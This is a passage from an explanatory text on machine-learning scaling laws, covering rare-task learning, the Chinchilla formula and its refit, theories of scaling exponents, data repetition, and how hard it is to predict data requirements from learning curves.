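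Guerzhoy's later paper adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either a standard assumption about computation is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a fair challenge to claims that no process can achieve human-level language, but it is weaker against the claim about learning, because evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

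### Rare tasks that small networks forget

Parity and Perfect-vs-Chance are artificial, but ordinary training can also miss a pattern in the data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to rare tasks when a network learns many tasks at once.

The first experiments used small artificial networks that learned 32 tasks together, some common and some rare. Each task depends on a series of features of decreasing importance. The best network with room for *N* features provably keeps the *N* with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

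Suppose two tasks make up 99% and 1% of the data, and in each the importance of the *j*th feature is 1/*j*². The most important feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.01. The ninth feature of the common task ranks above it, with a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and the tenth ranks just below it. A network with room for nine features will therefore use all nine for the common task, even though it could easily represent the rare one. With room for ten, it starts to learn the rare task.

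More data in the same proportions would not change this ranking. The network reaches the lowest average loss possible at its size, so training hasn't strictly failed, but the average gives the rare task too little weight.

The experiments showed how small networks lose what they learn about a rare task. Each rare example moves the parameters towards a solution of that task, but the common tasks pull them back before the next rare example arrives. A larger network can learn the common tasks so well that their gradients become weak, and it then retains what it learned about the rare task from one example to the next. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to about 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples at once, which left the task's overall frequency unchanged. Longer gaps harmed narrow networks much more than wide ones.

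They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed one of two invented tasks into this text. One was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With 100 symbols, each task had 10,000 possible questions, and they reserved half for testing.

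The frequency of the invented task ranged from 7.8 × 10^−3 down to 2.4 × 10^−8. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten training batches, or about 5,000 over a run of 50,000 steps. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. For modular addition, only larger models at higher frequencies went beyond memorising and answered the reserved questions correctly.

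The gradients followed the same pattern. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the gradient from the rest of the text was almost exactly perpendicular to the direction that would improve the comparison task, so it hardly interfered. In the model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from the rest of the text often had a random component along that direction, which obscured the task's own signal.

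The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reported that small models sometimes can't reliably learn rare tasks even in extremely long training runs. The direct evidence comes from the artificial networks, which did not improve when the researchers trained them ten times longer. For language models, the claim that unlimited data would not help is extrapolated from a fitted formula, and Huang and colleagues note that such formulas may not hold in the limit. They did not test language models trained on far more data than usual.

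They suggest that making a task more frequent in the data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. In the two-task example, raising the rare task from 1% to 5% of the data would let a network with room for only five features begin to learn it.

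## Scaling laws: how error has fallen with data in practice

Developers can rarely use theorems to predict how much a particular network's error will fall with more data, so they measure it. They train networks on larger and larger samples, record the error on new cases each time, and fit a formula to the results.

### How researchers measure a learning curve

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. For each task, they shuffled a large data set and drew samples from it, each about twice the size of the last, and measured every error on the same separate set of examples. They tried networks of many sizes on each sample and kept the one with the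 lowest error, because a network that suits a small sample may be too small for a large one.

A learning curve can have three parts. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, this lasted until there were roughly 25 photographs per category. After that, the error falls as a *power law*, in proportion to *D*^(−*b*), where *D* is the amount of data and *b* is the exponent. Each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Finally, the curve should flatten as it approaches the floor. Hestness and colleagues saw this flattening on toy problems, but none of their real tasks reached it.

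| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Transcribing speech | share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Classifying photographs | first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
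| Classifying photographs | all of five guesses wrong | 0.488 | 4 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents, and in some rows it extrapolates far beyond the measurements. For next-word prediction, the samples ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection. The error given by the fitted line falls by only about a third over that 400-fold increase.

All six exponents are below 0.5, although most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The two rows for photographs come from the same networks and pictures, so their exponents differ only because errors were counted differently.

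Changing the network had surprisingly little effect on how steeply error fell with data. Two very different designs had almost the same exponent for predicting the next word. For predicting characters, a different version of gradient descent lowered the whole error curve by about 5% without making it noticeably steeper. Because the curve is so shallow, achieving the same 5% reduction by adding data would take about 70% more of it.

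Error can also stop falling long before it reaches the floor. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger networks kept improving along the same trend. The small networks' remaining error was mostly approximation error.

These lines are straight partly because of the researchers' judgement. When the error on large samples rose above the line, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible, but it makes a real bend easy to mistake for bad tuning. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, notes that most studies of deep networks report power laws, but says that those without quantitative analysis may be only suggestive. It finds somewhat stronger evidence in later studies that cover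 many orders of magnitude.

### The Chinchilla formula

The developer of a language model has to choose the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* together, because the computation for training is roughly proportional to their product. To find the best combination, the DeepMind team behind *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* trained over 400 models. They had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team fitted this formula to the final losses:

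*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*E* is the floor, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, which corresponds to approximation error. *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from limited training, which combines estimation and optimisation error. Each model processed every token only once, so more tokens meant both more information and more training steps, and the formula can't separate their effects.

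The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data and found substantially different constants, so the figures below only illustrate the size of the effects.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. At that loss, the model typically assigns a probability of about 14% to the correct next token, compared with 18% at the floor of 1.69. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is lower, at 0.05, but its data term is 0.25, for a total of 1.99. Training the two models took about the same amount of computation, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher in practice too.

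Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many tokens, which for Chinchilla would be 17 trillion. Cutting the term to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as many, or 5 × 10^15. With unlimited text, a model of this size would still have a loss of 1.77, because the size term would remain. Halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, so halving the whole reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the computation.

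Developers often summarise the result as a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because it costs less to run afterwards. The rule therefore helps divide a training budget between model size and data, but it does not establish how much data is enough for a good solution.

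The measured curve also depends on how the training runs end. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers with ten times the computation to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. The DeepMind team recommended about 3.2 times as much of each, and traced part of the disagreement to the size of the training steps, which developers normally reduce towards the end of a run. The OpenAI researchers had used the same schedule for every run. Halfway through a long run the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. This made training on less data look worse than it is.

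### What the fit can and cannot establish

The measurements are strong evidence that more data improves results. The loss fell steadily over a hundredfold range of data. The advice drawn from these runs also held for Chinchilla, which had over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the runs.

Scaling-law fits don't prove convergence, because the formula assumes it. The term *B*/*D*^*b* shrinks to zero as the amount of data *D* grows, for any positive *B* and *b*, and no run came close enough to the floor to measure it. A curve with a floor of 1.72 and an exponent of 0.30 can stay within 0.01 of the fitted one from 5 to 500 billion tokens. The fitted floor, *E*, may also include more than the unpredictability of text. If transformers of every size shared a weakness that more data and parameters couldn't fix, the fit would include the resulting loss in *E*. A model could then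 approach *E* while remaining above the lowest achievable loss.

The DeepMind team had already seen a slight curve, rather than a straight line, in how the lowest loss fell as computation increased. Very small models therefore led to different predictions from larger ones, which the team left for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula, when fitted only to runs that used less computation, predicted runs that used more less accurately as the gap between them widened.

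### Where the exponents might come from

A good explanation of the exponent would give a reason to expect the curve to continue. It might also let a developer predict the curve before training anything.

Several theories predict the exponent from the dimension of the data. Suppose again that the examples lie on a surface with *d* dimensions, as photographs of a face do. If *D* examples are spread evenly over it, neighbouring ones are about *D*^(−1/*d*) apart. If a network has the correct value and slope at each example, its error between examples grows with the square of that distance, so its squared error is proportional to the fourth power, or *D*^(−4/*d*). The exponent should therefore be at least 4/*d*, and larger if the task is simpler than this argument assumes.

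Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, tested this in particle physics, where researchers know *d* before training. Their networks predict a quantity that determines how likely a particular collision is, and *d* is three times the number of outgoing particles, minus four. With three outgoing particles, *d* is 5 and the exponent should be at least 0.8. The researchers measured 1.7 to 1.9, depending on network size. Across 11 kinds of collision, the only outliers were those with two outgoing particles, probably because sharp peaks in the function violate the assumption that it is nearly straight between examples.

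A lower bound on the exponent gives only an upper bound on the amount of data needed, and that can be far too high. For one kind of collision with four outgoing particles, the bound is 0.5 and the measured exponent was 0.94. Extrapolating from a run with 320 examples using the bound gives 560,000 examples to reach the target error, but 17,000 were enough. For language, the theory can't give a bound because nobody knows *d*. An exponent of 0.28 would imply that *d* is at least 14, but this inference requires measuring the exponent first.

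Other theories attribute the exponent to how often different skills occur in the data. Suppose a network learns a skill after a fixed number of examples of it, and the *k*th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². With a hundred times as much data, the network can learn skills that are a hundred times rarer, so it learns ten times as many. The skills it still lacks make up a tenth as much of the data as before, so the loss from them also falls to a tenth, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. If the frequency is instead proportional to *k*^(−1.4), the exponent is about 0.29, close to Chinchilla's.

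However, nobody has a list of the skills in internet text and how often each occurs. Liu and Gore (2026) object in *Neural Scaling Universality* that theories of this kind require measuring such power laws in real language, and that the link between the theories' simplified models and real training is not well established.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closer to a prediction. They argue that more data help mainly because a model learns to use words from further back in the text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−β). In a sample of *D* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about *D*^(−1/2), so the model can only learn links up to a distance of about *D*^(1/(2β)). At the same time, each additional token of context makes the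 next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as *n*^(−γ). Together these give an exponent of

*b* = γ/(2β).

For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.3, a hundred times as much data reduces the noise to a tenth, lets the model use context ten times as long, and halves the reducible loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula with two kinds of transformer, on a collection of short stories written by language models and on Wikipedia articles. The measured curves matched the predictions, whose exponents Liu and Gore give as 0.14 to 0.19. Cagnetta and colleagues didn't fit any parameters to the learning curves, but they had to train models to estimate γ, which was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Simple counting can't provide γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The formula predicts the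 curve from properties of the text, but nobody can yet measure all of those properties without training a model.

*Superposition* explains a different exponent, the one for model size. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens as directions in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions overlap and a signal for one token slightly activates others. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that when many directions are well spread in *m* dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/*m*. Doubling the model's width *m* should therefore halve the loss from this interference, across a wide range of token frequencies. In four families of open models, they measured an exponent of 0.91, where the theory predicts 1.

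According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Liu and colleagues expect this power law to break down once the width matches the size of the vocabulary, because every token can then have its own direction. They did not study how the loss depends on the amount of data.

Liu and Gore have since also proposed an exponent of one third for data, almost regardless of the text. A language model's last operation, softmax, turns scores into probabilities. In their account, softmax shrinks the gradients as the model becomes more confident, which slows further progress. The part of the loss due to limited training then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. When every step uses fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so halving that part of the loss takes eight times as much data.

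When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in fits to four models from the open Pythia family, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They suggest that the lower exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues apply early in training, when predictions are still vague, and that an exponent of one third applies later. Researchers knew Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28 before anyone proposed this theory. Liu and Gore call it a hypothesis that needs more verification, but it makes a definite prediction for models that nobody has trained yet.

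A developer who knew the right exponent would still need the coefficient *B* to work out how much data to collect. With an exponent of one third, a *B* that is 26% higher doubles the data needed. Liu and Gore expect the coefficients to vary with the text, the network and the training settings, and they know of no theory that predicts them.

### When fresh data run out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once. Good text is scarce, especially in mathematics, programming and less widely used languages, so developers often train on the same text several times.

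*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) modelled this by replacing *D* with an effective amount of data. Let *U* be the number of different tokens and *R* the number of extra passes after the first. The effective amount is

*U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))],

where the constant *R*\* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Suppose *R*\* is 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, nearly as much as fresh data. Forty passes are worth only 15 times the text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

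Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that another pass over the same text can do harm, which this formula does not allow for. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, with up to 16 passes. After many passes the loss on new text rose, because the models were fitting peculiarities of the training text. This overfitting was worse for larger models and smaller collections of text, and it grew by more with each further pass.

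Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula, counts every repeated token as if it were fresh and then adds a penalty. In its simplest version the penalty is

*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *P* is a fitted constant. A repeated token therefore has two effects, since it gives the model more training but also more opportunity to overfit.

They then tested the model size and number of passes over the data that each law predicted would work best. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computation, these were 700 million parameters and 10 passes for the original Chinchilla formula, 950 million parameters and 7 passes for the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes for the new law. The three models reached a *perplexity* of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. Perplexity rises with the loss, so lower is better. The new law also had the best result at two smaller budgets.

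How much repetition a model tolerates also depends on the training settings. One of these is *weight decay*, which discourages overfitting by steadily pulling parameters towards zero. At ten times the usual strength, it reduced the penalty constant by about 70%. Lovelace and colleagues suggest that this reduction could explain an earlier finding, from 2025, that the best weight decay is far stronger than usual when data is fixed and computation is unlimited.

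Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the number of different examples *D* from the total number of examples processed, *T*, which includes repetitions. Their formula is

*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), with *h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β + *c* × *N*^γ/*D*^δ.

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and the Greek letters are new constants to be fitted. The three terms of *h* represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. *L*₀ is the loss from guessing evenly among all possible answers. The formula never predicts a loss above *L*₀, so it covers all three parts of a learning curve. The Chinchilla formula has no such cap, and for fewer than about a million training tokens it predicts a higher loss than guessing evenly among 32,000 possible tokens.

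Bryant and Liu tested the formula on handwritten digits, small photographs, simulations of fluid flow and short stories, and on five published sets of language-model results. They fitted each law to part of the results, then used it to predict the results of the runs with the most computation or the most data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 such tests.

It also describes what unlimited computation can achieve with fixed data. As *T* grows, the training term vanishes but the overfitting term stays. A larger model reduces the first term of *h* and increases the last, so each amount of data has a best model size, and even at that size the error stays above the floor. With all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. Only more distinct examples could lower the limit, although a different training method would change the constants.

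In this formula, extra passes over the data never increase the loss, whereas in Lovelace and colleagues' law they eventually do. This is largely because Lovelace and colleagues used the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss at any point during training, which a developer can get by stopping training at that point.

Describing the amount of data therefore takes more than one number. In the test with 500 million different tokens, every model was trained with the same amount of computation. The best model processed the least text, 1.5 billion tokens including repetitions, which left enough computation for a larger model, while the worst processed the most, 5 billion. A claim that a task needs a billion examples is incomplete unless it specifies how many of them are different, how often the model is trained on each one and how large the model is.

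The balance also depends on the price of data. When each example requires a medical expert's label or an expensive simulation, Bryant and Liu's formula favours fewer examples and more passes over them. If data were free, the formula would give the same recommendation as Chinchilla.

Researchers still disagree about how far repetition can replace fresh text at the largest scale. Liu and Gore argue that language models are limited by training steps rather than unique data. Once a collection is large and varied enough, they expect further steps on the same text may continue to lower the loss. Lovelace and colleagues found that this fails for small collections, but the largest they tested had 6 billion unique tokens, about 0.04% of the 15 trillion reported for Llama 3.

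## Predicting the amount of data from a measured curve

People planning a project usually want to use a learning curve in reverse, to find out how much data a given result will take. The question is older than scaling laws. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* (Lauer, 1995), a doctoral thesis on programs that learn language from text, describes a hypothetical team that buys one batch of training data, builds its system and then must decide whether a second batch is worth the money. The team could only extrapolate its learning curve, which Lauer called "a tricky business", because "the field lacks a predictive theory of data requirements".

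The rule of thumb was ten examples per parameter, but it was not very accurate. One system Lauer compared, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, had about 430,000 parameters. It reached 95% accuracy with some 50,000 words of training text, or about one word for every nine parameters. Twenty times as much text raised the accuracy only to 97%. A few common patterns make up most of any text, so a system can do well even if most of its parameters have hardly any data. The general bound from learning theory was always at least 64 examples per parameter, which was far too many to be useful.

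The main change since then is that developers can now measure curves over several orders of magnitude and fit them closely with formulas. But no theory yet predicts the whole curve before anyone has trained a model, so predicting a data requirement still means extrapolating, and small errors in the curve become large errors in the predicted amount of data.

### Solving the formula for the data

The Chinchilla formula gives the loss for a chosen number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*. Solved for the tokens, it becomes

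*D* = [*B* / (*L*_target − *E* − *A*/*N*^*a*)]^(1/*b*).

The denominator is the target loss minus the floor *E* and the loss due to limited model size, which leaves the amount of loss that can come from limited data. If it is zero or negative, no amount of data is enough. With the published exponent, the power 1/*b* is about 3.5, so a 1% error in the denominator changes the predicted amount of data by about 3.5%.

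The published constants are not the best fit to the DeepMind team's own results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. When they fitted the formula again, the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. The table shows how many tokens are needed under each fit if there is no limit on model size.

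| Target loss | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95 billion | 120 billion |
| 1.9 | 380 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 1.85 | 1 trillion | 14 trillion |
| 1.8 | 3.9 trillion | no amount is enough |

The fits nearly agree at a loss of 2.0, where the chart's colour scale starts. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 4 times as much text according to the published constants and about 9 times as much according to the refit. With the published constants, a loss of 1.8 requires about a quarter of the text that Llama 3 reportedly used, but with the refit, no amount of text is enough to reach it.

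The loss approaches its floor faster in the refit, but the floor is higher. Cutting the data term to a tenth takes about 540 times as much data in the refit, compared with about 3,700 times as much with an exponent of 0.28.

The DeepMind team confirmed that the difference arose mainly because its numerical search for the best constants had stopped too early. Such a search stops when further steps hardly improve the fit. The team had averaged the misfit over all runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look tiny. This also made the constants look much more certain than they were. Error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required around 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

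Rounding also caused some error. The source files of the DeepMind paper give the floor as 1.6934 and the exponent as 0.2849, and the table above uses these values. Rounding them to 1.69 and 0.28 raises the data required for a loss of 1.9 from 380 billion tokens to 570 billion.

The refit leaves out five runs that had very little text for the size of their models and unusually high losses. Including them raises the floor to 1.89 and the exponent to 0.45. Going from a loss of 2.0 to 1.9 would then take about 200 times as much data, because 1.9 is almost at the floor.

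This sensitivity follows from the formula. If the true curve lies a small amount δ above the fitted one, and the target is a distance *g* above the lowest loss that the model can reach, the data requirement grows by a factor of roughly

e^(δ/(*bg*)).

On the refitted curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss raises the amount of data required by about 17% for a target loss of 2.0, 40% for 1.9 and 170% for 1.85. These are exact values, which the approximation understates near the floor. The standard error of the refit's floor is 0.03, about the same as the distance between the floor and 1.85, so the fit gives almost no information about how much data is needed to reach that target.

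### Different curves that fit equally well

Very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well, so a better numerical search would not fully solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed this in *Ambiguous Fits* with four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They first fitted the formula in the standard way, running a numerical search from about 3,000 starting points and keeping the best result. Then they looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well.

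When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. The curves assume 20 tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of the data, and the data needed differed by a factor of about 4 to 12.

Part of this spread arose because the standard fitting methods missed the best fit, leaving a misfit 2% to 180% above the true minimum. But even when Mlodozeniec and Frei allowed only fits within 1% of the best in an artificial example, two curves implied amounts of computation that differed by a factor of 75.

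To find the true minimum, they divided the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss, so a box's lowest and highest predictions are at two opposite corners. If even the most favourable predictions in this range fit worse than the best constants found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test.

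The same method can give a guaranteed range for the predictions of all near-best fits, and Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend considering this whole range instead of relying on one curve. For formulas with five constants, such as Chinchilla's, computing the range at the precision they needed would have taken more computation than they had available. Their factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from a less thorough search, which can only understate the spread. But these factors compare the two most extreme curves, so they don't measure the error of a typical forecast.

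### How much text a larger model should get

Choices of this kind also explain why the OpenAI and DeepMind teams disagreed about how data should grow with model size. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that a model ten times as large get only about 2.2 times as much text, whereas DeepMind's Chinchilla rule calls for ten times as much. If the model grows a thousandfold, the two recommendations differ by a factor of about 90.

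The different schedules for reducing the step size explain only part of this. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), describes a later study that reproduced both results by changing how the step size rises at the start of training, how it falls later, which parameters count towards model size, and other training settings.

When Kaplan and colleagues counted a model's parameters, they left out the *embedding*, the table that assigns a list of numbers to each token. A small transformer with 50,000 possible tokens might have 26 million parameters in its embedding and 19 million elsewhere, so leaving out the embedding cuts its count by more than half. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the embedding is only about 1% of the total. Leaving it out therefore shrank the count much more for small models than for large ones, which made the best model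 size seem to rise more steeply with computation than it really did.

The start of training had a similar effect. Developers usually raise the step size gradually during a warm-up period. If this period has the same length in every run, it takes up a larger share of short runs, so it distorts the results for small budgets most.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law when they tuned the other training settings carefully. The counting method may therefore matter less than this history suggests. But they compared how well each law predicted the loss, and a law can predict the loss well and still imply a different split between parameters and text.

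The Chinchilla rule has held up better than the Chinchilla constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found its advice robust. One reason is that how fast data should grow relative to model size depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, not on the floor or the coefficients. In the refit the exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, so both should grow at nearly the same rate.

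The exact number of tokens per parameter is less certain because it depends on the coefficients. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team used 20 and its other two methods also supported about 20. The refit agrees with 20, but for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40.

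### How large the errors usually are

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) measured the accuracy of forecasts using the losses of 485 language models from over 40 families. The models in a family share a design and a source of text but differ in size and amount of training. For each family, the researchers set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others and compared the predicted loss of the largest model with its actual loss.

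The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. It would be hard to do much better, because two models that differ only in their random starting values can have losses up to 3.5% apart. A 4% error is small enough for many decisions about model design. Choshen and colleagues found no widely adopted design change with a reported benefit smaller than that.

For predicting data requirements, however, a 4% error is large. At a loss of 2.0, it is 0.08. If the true curve lies that far above the predicted one, reaching the target takes 2.9 times as much data as expected with the published Chinchilla constants, and 4.8 times as much with the refit. In one experiment that Choshen and colleagues cite, doubling the training text of a model with 400 million parameters lowered its loss by about 4%, so a typical forecasting error was about as large as the effect of doubling the data.

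The forecasts were still much more accurate than simply assuming the largest model would do only as well as the best smaller one, an assumption that gave an average error of 18%.

Choshen and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of training runs needed by using the constants for model size from another model family. This worked very well for OLMo, where models with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of one with 7 billion to within 1%. It worked badly for OPT, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters. Predictions for that model were off by 37% when they came from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, by 25% from one with 13 billion and by 15% from one with 30 billion.

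To deal with this noise, they advise developers to fit the formula to losses recorded throughout training, not just at the end, but to discard roughly the first tenth of each run. Several small models can be more useful than a single large one, because one unlucky run then affects the prediction less. A developer with enough compute can also start training the target model itself. After about a third of the run, its final loss is usually predictable, because the developer only has to extrapolate the effect of more tokens.

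Readers of scaling-law papers often can't check the forecasts. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 shared their analysis code. Most papers that gave the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the measured range a scaling law remains accurate. They propose a checklist covering the formula, the training runs, the choice of measurements and the fitting method.

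### A direct test with images

Most of this work predicts the loss for a given amount of data. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested predictions of how much data a given accuracy requires. Their tasks included classifying photographs and locating cars and other objects in street scenes. They usually started with a tenth of a data set, trained a network on up to ten subsets of it, fitted a curve to the accuracy and estimated how many images they would need to reach a higher accuracy. They could check the estimates because they had the rest of each data set.

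On ImageNet, their network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images, two thirds of that number. The curves' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000, up to about a third of the true number.

Predicting from a tenth of the images was harder. The curve that then predicted accuracy best, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points, was based on the arctangent function. Its estimate was 4.5 million images, five times as many as needed, so a developer who chose the curve with the most accurate predictions would have collected the most unneeded images. Power laws usually underestimated the amount needed. For some accuracy targets on ImageNet, relying on a single power-law estimate would have supplied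 only 43% of the images needed.

Lucas and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to collect data in up to five rounds and fit the curve again after each, so that the last extrapolation is short. With five rounds, fitting a power law led to collecting at least 85% of the images needed on ImageNet. The second is to aim slightly above the real target. They chose the smallest margin that would have met every target on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the other data sets. With both remedies, three of the four kinds of curve led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data.

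The margin can lead to a large overestimate if there is only one round. In one street-scene task, it raised a power-law estimate from 58% of the data needed to about 25 times the data needed. Where the curve is nearly flat, even a slightly higher target takes far more data.

A developer with only one round left can instead fit several kinds of curve and use the lowest and highest estimates as a range. For image classification, this range contained the true requirement over 80% of the time. But the range can be too wide to help much. For 3D object detection, estimating from a tenth of the data gave an average range of 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement.

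The test was fairly easy, because the target never required more than about ten times the starting data. Lucas and colleagues also simulated the rounds by interpolating between accuracies they had already measured, which removes some of the noise a real project would face.

### Curves that bend or rise

All these methods assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last measurement. Gernandt, Roschkowski and Cherifi (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, found cases where it doesn't. They trained about 60,000 networks to predict the motion of simulated physical systems, such as a chain of masses connected by springs. They then fitted power laws whose exponent can change at certain points, which they call *breaks*.

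For the spring system, one fitted curve has an exponent of 0.69 up to about 2,400 data points, around 3 from there to about 7,600, and 0.29 beyond that. Halving the error takes about 1.3 times as much data in the middle range and about 11 times as much in the last. Extrapolating from measurements up to 2,000 points would have predicted too little improvement from the next few thousand, and extrapolating from measurements up to 7,000 would have predicted far too much. Gernandt and colleagues conclude that experiments with fewer than about 10,000 points could not have predicted how the error changes with more data.

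For an electric motor, the last break came at about 3,900 points. The error then fell smoothly between 8,000 and 64,000 points, so forecasts made in that range would have worked. But the engineer can't tell from a straight stretch of the curve whether another break will follow. All three network designs produced similar data curves for the same system, so the position of the breaks seems to depend more on the system than on the network. The simulated data contained no noise, so breaks might be harder to recognise in real measurements.

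The parity networks of Barak and colleagues are a more extreme case. The networks' loss stayed flat for a long time before it suddenly dropped, and anyone who extrapolated from the flat part would have predicted that more data would never help.

More data can even make a learner worse for a while. Suppose a learner predicts a number by multiplying each of 100 inputs by a weight and adding up the results, and gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected squared error above the minimum can be calculated exactly. With a noise variance of 1 and true weights whose squares add up to 5, the results are:

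| Examples | Squared error above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 10.5 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

This is double descent again, with a growing number of examples instead of a growing model. When there are almost as many examples as weights, the learner can still fit every example exactly, but only by using large weights that also reproduce the noise. A power law through the first two rows predicts an error of 3.2 at 90 examples, which is much too low, and 2.8 at 200, which is much too high. A suitable penalty on large weights removes the peak, which is one reason the shape of a learning curve depends on the training method as well as the task.

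### Better curves from small models

Some of the irregularity in measured curves can be avoided by better tuning of the *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the step size. Many researchers consider scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie and colleagues trained transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters and found that poor tuning was the main problem.

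At each model size, they tried many random combinations of settings and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, eight times as large as the largest one used for the fit. Gradually reducing the step size during training also cut the squared prediction error by 98%.

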